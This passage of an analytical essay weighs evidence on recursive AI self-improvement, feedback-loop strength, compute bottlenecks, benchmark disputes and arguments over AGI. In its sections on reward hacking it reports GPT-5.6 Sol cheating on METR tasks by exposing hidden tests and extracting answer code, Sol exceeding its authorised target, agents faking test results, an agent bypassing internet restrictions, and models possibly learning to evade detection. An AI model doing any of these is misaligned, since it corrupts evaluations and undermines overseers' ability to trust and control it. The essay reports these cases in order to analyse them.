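Even a perfect AI researcher has to wait for a training run to finish. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the time each AI system takes to produce its successor the "generation time", and argues that growth can't become infinite in finite time unless this shrinks rapidly towards zero. For example, if the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many generations fit into two years. If no generation can take less than three months, there will never be more than four a year.

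Progress could be very fast even if a singularity is unlikely. If four successive three-month generations improved software by factors of 2, 4, 8 and 16, the software would be 1,024 times as good after a year. Growth of this kind is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. Forethought considers it a neglected possibility.

Working in parallel doesn't remove the wait if each experiment depends on the result of the last. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a report for Epoch AI in which the economist Phil Trammell argues that such constraints could delay a singularity even after AI has automated research.

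The supply of chips can also grow, but that takes longer. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates a software loop from loops in which AI improves chip technology and chip production, with longer delays at each stage. Even if the software loop is too weak alone, the loops together may be strong enough for improvements to compound. A more capable model also earns more revenue, which can be used to buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include these economic effects in their condition but leave them out of their calibration, partly because the larger effects would take longer.

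Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar has risen about 1.5-fold a year, and spending on hardware about 2.5-fold. Together with a threefold yearly gain in software, this makes effective computing power grow about 11-fold a year. If spending stopped growing, that would fall to 4.5-fold. Spending can't keep growing at the same rate for long, since another ten years would multiply it by more than 9,500. Construction already faces local opposition, which Cunningham and colleagues report led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

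### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates that to sustain itself, the feedback loop of AI improving AI would need to be 5 to 10 times as strong as it is now. He expects AI to keep improving very quickly and to become superhuman in fields where a program can check the answers, but he doubts that this will lead to runaway progress without a major conceptual breakthrough.

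Naam's estimate is more pessimistic than the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, in which the loop would need to be less than twice as strong. Much of this gap could come from how far one trusts staff reports of their own productivity. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, cites Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that Mythos Preview made Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive, rather than the four times they reported. With 1.6 in place of 4, Cunningham and colleagues' formula gives a strength of about 0.19. The loop would then need to be about five times as strong, which is the lower end of Naam's range.

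Naam's best evidence comes from OpenAI's records of real research tasks. OpenAI's models succeeded without help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their success rate was 80% on tasks of about 15 minutes, and July's results were similar to the average for the first seven months of 2026. Naam compares those 15 minutes with the four hours that benchmark scores would suggest for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. If a project needed 20 of the shorter tasks in a row and any failure ruined it, an 86% success rate would give it only a 5% chance of succeeding without help.

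These figures are strong evidence that OpenAI was far from a closed loop in July. But an agent can often notice a mistake and try again, and researchers may have given better models harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. The figures are also weaker evidence about acceleration than about autonomy, because Cunningham and colleagues' condition doesn't require AI to work alone. A model that needs frequent correction could meet it if each new version made the people correcting it productive enough.

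Naam also argued in September that research brings diminishing returns and that there was no sign yet of faster progress. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whom Noahpinion cites, agree that returns are diminishing. They find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has cost more, and they conclude from an economic model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Naam's claim about pace has held up less well than his claim about returns, because METR found faster progress in its November assessment of Anthropic once it included unreleased models.

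### What METR found about bottlenecks

METR's evaluators looked for evidence that algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months, and found none. thezvi concludes that there are "no clear bottlenecks in the way", and that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also points out that forecasters had expected much less. Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

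This is important evidence because METR saw data that economists usually have to guess. However, thezvi's conclusion is stronger than METR's finding. A chip shortage could allow progress to continue at its current pace but keep it from speeding up. METR sees a significant risk of further acceleration, but warns that it may have missed important bottlenecks. Its view of them changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and it wasn't confident in its final assessment. Anthropic removed the detailed analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders can't check which limits METR considered or how close they were.

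Anthropic also kept adding computing power during the period the finding covers. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but this doesn't show that the acceleration would have happened if compute hadn't grown at all. Cunningham and colleagues' definition of self-sustaining requires that it would have.

Patel argues that progress will accelerate further because AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which models suddenly improved. In both, he thinks, researchers can check results and make progress by persistently combining known ideas. This is convincing for a faster kernel, which a program can test in seconds. It is much less convincing for a new architecture that shows its value only in a large model, because testing it, unlike checking a proof, takes up a laboratory's chips for months.

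### Deliberate slowing

Companies can also slow the loop on purpose. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that in September the company extended a pause to its most capable models' use of tools. Pausing tool use affects the loop more directly than delaying a training run, because it takes AI systems that do research away from the work.

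A short pause delays progress without changing r, so a loop that was strong enough before the pause would still be strong enough afterwards. Noahpinion estimates that even halving the pace of progress would postpone an intelligence explosion only from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037, and regards the extra years as a small gain, but their value depends on how people use them. A pause that ends only when a company has solved a safety problem could also last much longer than one with a fixed end date.

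### What to watch over the next year

The index scores of the next few models will help show whether improvements compound, but a higher rate of progress isn't enough to show that they do. If Anthropic's pace stays at about twice its old level, a loop below the threshold could explain it. The evidence for thezvi's view would be stronger if the pace kept rising to three or four times the old level while spending on people and chips grew no faster than before.

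Several other measurements would separate the positions more directly:

| What to measure | Result that favours a self-sustaining loop | Result that favours a weaker loop |
|---|---|---|
| Progress when a company's supply of chips stops growing | The pace keeps rising | The pace falls |
| Research done by similar teams with an older and a newer model | At least 15% more per index point, if r is about 1 | Much less than 15%, or a gain that shrinks with each model |
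| Length of real research task that a model finishes unaided 80% of the time | Rises from 15 minutes to days | Stays well under a few hours |
| Cost of each further gain in a contest such as the NanoGPT speedrun | AI agents keep finding gains at a stable or falling cost | The cost climbs after an initial burst |

The comparison between teams is the most useful for Cunningham and colleagues' condition because it would measure how much a better model improves research, which is the number they know least about. It would also avoid relying on what staff believe about their own speed.

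Companies already hold some of the other data. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends tracking how companies divide their computing power, how much of their research budget goes on chips instead of people, how many researchers they employ, and how those researchers spend their time. If companies moved a large share of their chips from experiments to AI agents and progress didn't slow, that would suggest that labour can replace experiments. If experiments were the bottleneck, we would expect companies to keep most of their chips for experiments however good the agents became.

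The rental price of chips is easier for outsiders to see. Todd expects it to rise if the value of AI workers grows faster than the supply of chips. He reported that it rose 30% over four months in early 2026, after years of falling by about 30% annually. But ordinary customers also compete for those chips, so a high price could mean only that AI products are selling well.

METR's finding about bottlenecks covers the period to autumn 2027. If Anthropic's progress has slowed by then without a pause or a cut in staff or chips, the most likely explanation will be a limit the evaluators missed.

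## Whether higher scores add up to general intelligence

The sixth premise of the layered argument, that a long enough chain of successors ends in a general system, depends heavily on the evaluator. The chain keeps the designs that score best on tests people choose, so improvements could compound for years and still produce a system that excels only at what those tests reward.

### When a measure becomes a target

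In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure becomes less reliable when people make it a target. If hospital managers earn bonuses for short waiting lists, they can shorten them by treating patients faster or by making it harder to join.

Reward hacking is the same problem in AI. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how it develops in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They treated one large judge model as the true standard and trained smaller judges to imitate it. They then optimised a language model's answers against a smaller judge and tracked both scores. The smaller judge's score kept rising, while the true score rose at first and then fell. When they simply picked the best of many answers, the gain in the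 true score was roughly

R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the judge. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the gain peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and disappears when d reaches 10. Better judges allow a higher peak.

Repeating a noisy test reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't correct for a biased judge. A judge that overrates long answers will overrate them on new questions too, so confirming each change with a second set of questions wouldn't expose the problem. A long chain of AI designers also optimizes for its evaluator's scores far more than a single training run does.

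### Three estimates for one model

METR ran into reward hacking in June 2026 when it tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gave Sol over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

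METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, Sol put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends on what METR does with such attempts:

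| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The second interval extends to more than five years of full-time work because excluding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

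None of these methods is clearly right. Counting a cheat as a failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models and couldn't fully automate AI research.

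AI systems that design their successors would have to make this judgement automatically. An evaluator that missed the cheating would give Sol a time horizon over 20 times as long and probably choose it to design the next model. Some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents faked test results, which posed the same danger on a smaller scale. A cheating detector would help only against the kinds of cheating it recognises.

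METR found it reassuring that Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It warned that if future models misbehave much less, they may only have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI later tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorised target. Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. Astra may behave better, but the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of generative AI, notes in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it also seems harder to monitor than earlier models. That makes it harder to rule out that Astra has only learned to avoid detection.

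### Fields with cheap checks and fields without

How easily a model can cheat depends on the field. A sound proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so a model can't raise its score with a persuasive but wrong proof. It could still prove the wrong theorem if someone mistranslated the problem into formal language. Software tests give weaker protection because they cover only some of the inputs a program might receive.

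Nobody has a comparable test for whether a research question is worth studying. Long projects also take months to produce a result. A one-second check can be run over 31 million times a year, while a thousand six-month projects running in parallel produce only 2,000 results in that time. Engineers can train a model to predict the results early, but its predictions then become the target, and Goodhart's law applies again.

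The sixth premise could still hold if skills learned in checkable fields carried over to the others. Breaking a problem into parts, noticing mistakes and trying again after a failure are useful in almost any work. There is good evidence that skills transfer between neighbouring fields. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model on programming tasks that it set for itself. Its average score on mathematics tests rose by about 15 percentage points, although it had trained on no mathematics problems. However, those tests also have definite answers that a program can check.

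Astra's results are mixed on whether its skill in mathematics transfers to less structured work. OpenAI reported a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports scores of 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one that tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow. The lower scores alone don't show poor transfer, because the tests differ in difficulty.

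Comparing Astra with Sol is more informative. Astra scored higher at operating a computer, with 72.6% to Sol's 65.7%. But Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company, found no improvement on its overall index. Astra also ranked well below Sol on a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations, and did worse at customer support and at reasoning about long documents.

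This partly supports Marcus, who expects AI to do best in fields with checkable answers and to have many problems with open-ended work. But Astra also did worse at scientific programming, where a computer can check much of the work. A better test of transfer would give one of two copies of a model extra training on code and proofs alone. Experts could then compare the two copies' work on open-ended projects without knowing which copy had produced it.

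### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Astra's most disputed result came from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark designed to test how well a system learns something unfamiliar. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games.

The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation runs the benchmark. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reports results with two harnesses, or scaffolds. The standard harness is the same for every company's model and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, called the provider adapter, uses features OpenAI designed for Astra. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories so that the model can keep using them.

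| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

News reports often compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says the site's own coverage did too. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

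OpenAI had already objected to the standard harness in July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it reported that retaining Sol's reasoning and compressing its history let the model solve all six levels of one game. No leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first level of that game. The objection is reasonable because a person playing a game remembers what she was just thinking. ARC Prize also has good reason to keep the standard harness, which makes different companies' models comparable. It believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

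At maximum effort, the adapter raised Astra's score by about 36 points without changing the model's weights. The high score therefore depends on both the model and its scaffold, and people designed the scaffold. But an AI might have designed a similar improvement, since the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents learned to summarise their own long histories.

Critics also noticed that the score in OpenAI's announcement changed from 98.6% in an advance draft to 99.9% on its website. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, attributed this and other changing figures to "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under slightly different conditions to find the highest score. ARC Prize's results include both numbers, 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI may have just switched to the higher one. Picking the best of six settings exaggerates a result, but even the lowest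 of the six scores was 96.7%.

The number of actions is stronger evidence of skilful learning. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead in efficiency even after AI systems could finish the games. Astra also wrote compact notes in its own notation, recording objects, rules and planned moves. Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs explicit models of this kind, calls this vindicating but says the key question is how robust the ability is.

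### Whether Astra is AGI

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, believes the company has reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), though he left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. Three days later, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. Fortune (2026) reports that Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so, since OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips. Huang's claim could be true even if he had such an incentive, but he gave no definition of AGI to check it against.

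ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It describes Astra as meaningful progress towards this but is "not claiming that it is AGI". The games in its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations outside a computer. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it said a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. On this view, an AGI should pass ARC-AGI-3, but other systems could pass it too.

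François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, was similarly cautious about the first of them. In a comment that Willison quotes, he calls it the simplest possible test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In his view, failing it indicated that a system had almost no ability to adapt, while passing it showed only that the system had at least some fluid intelligence.

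Marcus has a broader standard. At the end of 2024, he made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, on whether AI systems would be able to perform at least eight of ten demanding tasks by the end of 2027. Brundage will give $20,000 to charity if they can't, and Marcus will give $2,000 if they can. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports that Marcus thinks Astra might be able to perform one or two of the tasks.

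The consultancy Forrester, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, accuses the sceptics of moving the goalposts and argues that several of the ten tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. That is a fair criticism of the list as a definition of AGI, since one task is to make a Nobel-calibre discovery, which most people couldn't do. But Marcus and Brundage fixed their tasks long before Astra existed, and ARC Prize published its warning in advance, so neither changed the standard in response to the result.

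Part of the disagreement comes from assuming that intelligence is a single scale that ranks every system. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues against this assumption. If an AI's abilities are spread differently from a person's, it could make a foolish mistake and still be generally intelligent, or score excellently on one kind of task without having broad ability. The second possibility is a direct problem for the sixth premise, because each generation in a chain could score higher than the last without its designers knowing how far the improvement extends beyond the test.

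ARC Prize is considering how its next benchmarks should test recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation. A chain of AI systems that had each designed the next using ARC-AGI-3 as the evaluator would have almost nothing left to gain from it, and someone would have to choose a new test.

### Chollet's argument against improvement in isolation

Chollet had argued in 2017 that an intelligence explosion was impossible. Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, quotes his own summary of the case, which can be set out as follows:

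1. Intelligence is always suited to particular situations. A brain works as part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture.
2. People's environment currently limits what they can achieve more than their brains do.
3. Most human intelligence is stored outside individual brains, in tools, books and institutions.
4. A system that improves only its own "brain" will therefore soon meet limits in everything around it.

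Chollet illustrated the first step by asking whether a human brain in an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea would survive more than a few days. He also pointed out that science already improves itself, because discoveries lead to better instruments and methods. In his view, its progress has still been roughly linear, because each new discovery takes more effort.

Yudkowsky answered within days in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Chollet had mocked the idea that intelligence is a superpower giving its owner almost supernatural control over the environment. Yudkowsky replied that this describes humans well from a chimpanzee's point of view. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to build aircraft, so a difference between brains can matter a great deal even in the same surroundings.

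The comparison doesn't settle the argument, because people had modern brains for tens of thousands of years before they built aircraft. A better brain made our technology possible, but accumulated knowledge was necessary too. The first step of Chollet's argument also relies partly on the no-free-lunch theorem, which doesn't rule out a system that is good at nearly all the problems people face.

Yudkowsky also noted that Go programs had recently improved very quickly without anything he would call a self-improving AI. AlphaGo Zero improved this quickly in almost complete isolation, which was possible only because the rules of Go contain everything relevant to the game.

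Chollet's argument is therefore strongest against a chain of AI systems that receives no new problems or observations, and weaker against one inside an AI company, which starts with a large part of civilisation's written knowledge and can run experiments. Such a chain would still have to wait for laboratories, factories and people, so its progress would depend on how quickly its surroundings changed as well as on its intelligence.

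### Systems that invent their own tasks

If a fixed test keeps a chain narrow, one remedy is to let the system invent its own tasks, as Clune proposed for AI-GAs. Researchers call a process open-ended if it keeps producing things that are new and worth learning from. Edward Hughes, Michael Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave a more exact definition in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). They imagine an observer who watches a system's successive outputs and tries to predict the next one.

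Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

- Novelty: whatever the observer has seen so far, some later item will be harder to predict, so ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T) for some T′ after T.
- Learnability: seeing more items makes a given later item easier to predict, so ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) when t′ is larger than t.

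A ticking clock fails the first condition because nothing new happens. Television static fails the second because watching it for longer doesn't help.

The definition makes open-endedness depend on an observer, but someone still has to choose that observer. An observer who knows mathematics can learn from a sequence of theorems that would look like noise to one who doesn't. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended for a human Go player, although it could only play Go, so a system can be open-ended without becoming general.

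*Absolute Zero* replaces the observer with a calculation. One copy of the model proposes coding tasks, another tries to solve them, and a computer runs the code to check the answers. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed, so a task that the solver completes one time in ten gives a reward of 0.9. Tasks that the solver always or never completes give no reward. This keeps the tasks difficult but possible, and no person has to write them.

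The rule can identify hard tasks but not important ones, so a proposer could earn high rewards forever with awkward puzzles about rearranging lists. Zhao and colleagues also relied on running code to check the answers, so the system couldn't get reliable marks for tasks it set itself in history or medicine.

In *OMNI* (2023), Jenny Zhang, Clune and colleagues tried to steer a learner towards important tasks by asking a language model which tasks were interestingly different from those the learner had already mastered. This helped the learner avoid trivial variations. But the language model got its standard for what was interesting from human writing, so the choice of tasks still depended indirectly on human judgement.

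Engineers could select systems by how well they do in the world, as happens in evolution. For instance, they might keep any system that earned enough money to pay for its own computing power. This would remove people's opinions about individual tasks from the selection, but it would reward whatever makes money, including fraud and very narrow services. Evolution also doesn't guarantee general intelligence, since most living things are still microbes.

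### LeCun's objection to the starting point

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, thinks today's language models are the wrong foundation for AGI. He describes the idea of scaling them into AGI as nonsense, according to an NDTV opinion piece, *Every Tech Bro Loves His Movable AGI Goalpost*. He argues that people learn how the world works mainly by watching it and acting in it, and that much of this knowledge never appears in text. He has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through sight as the largest language models get from text. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed systems that learn to predict the consequences of actions and use those predictions to plan. The predictions would be abstract, leaving out details that nobody could predict.

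His point about missing knowledge is plausible for physical skills. The argument from the quantity of visual data is less convincing, because children who are born blind also become generally intelligent. Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 counts against the view that current models can't learn how an unfamiliar environment works, but those environments are simple and their rules never vary. OpenAI has also published too little about Astra's design for outsiders to know how far it differs from an ordinary language model.

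*Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (Bui, 2025) goes much further and argues that current neural networks can't produce AGI at any size, partly because they can't reorganise their own structure. The argument is conceptual and isn't backed by a decisive experiment. It also doesn't apply directly to recursive design, in which another system can change a network's structure between generations.

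Supporters of recursive design can similarly answer LeCun that a language model doesn't have to become the general system if it can design a different kind of system that does. A designer need not resemble its product, just as the people who designed transformers don't resemble them. Genewein and colleagues treat a change of paradigm and recursive improvement as separate routes beyond AGI, but note that both could happen at once. They could also happen together before AGI.

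A chain of AI systems can move to a better starting point only if its evaluations show that the new one is better. ASI-Arch accepted only designs that used linear attention or something that needed similarly little compute, and scored them mainly on text. A system that learned from video would probably have failed that evaluation even if it was the first step towards something better. New approaches also often do worse at first than methods that engineers have refined for years.

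People could prepare for this by keeping several starting points and giving each its own tests. For LeCun's approach, a suitable test might measure how well a robot handles an unfamiliar object after watching a few hours of video. They would also have to decide how long to keep funding a line of designs that scored worse than language models on every established benchmark.
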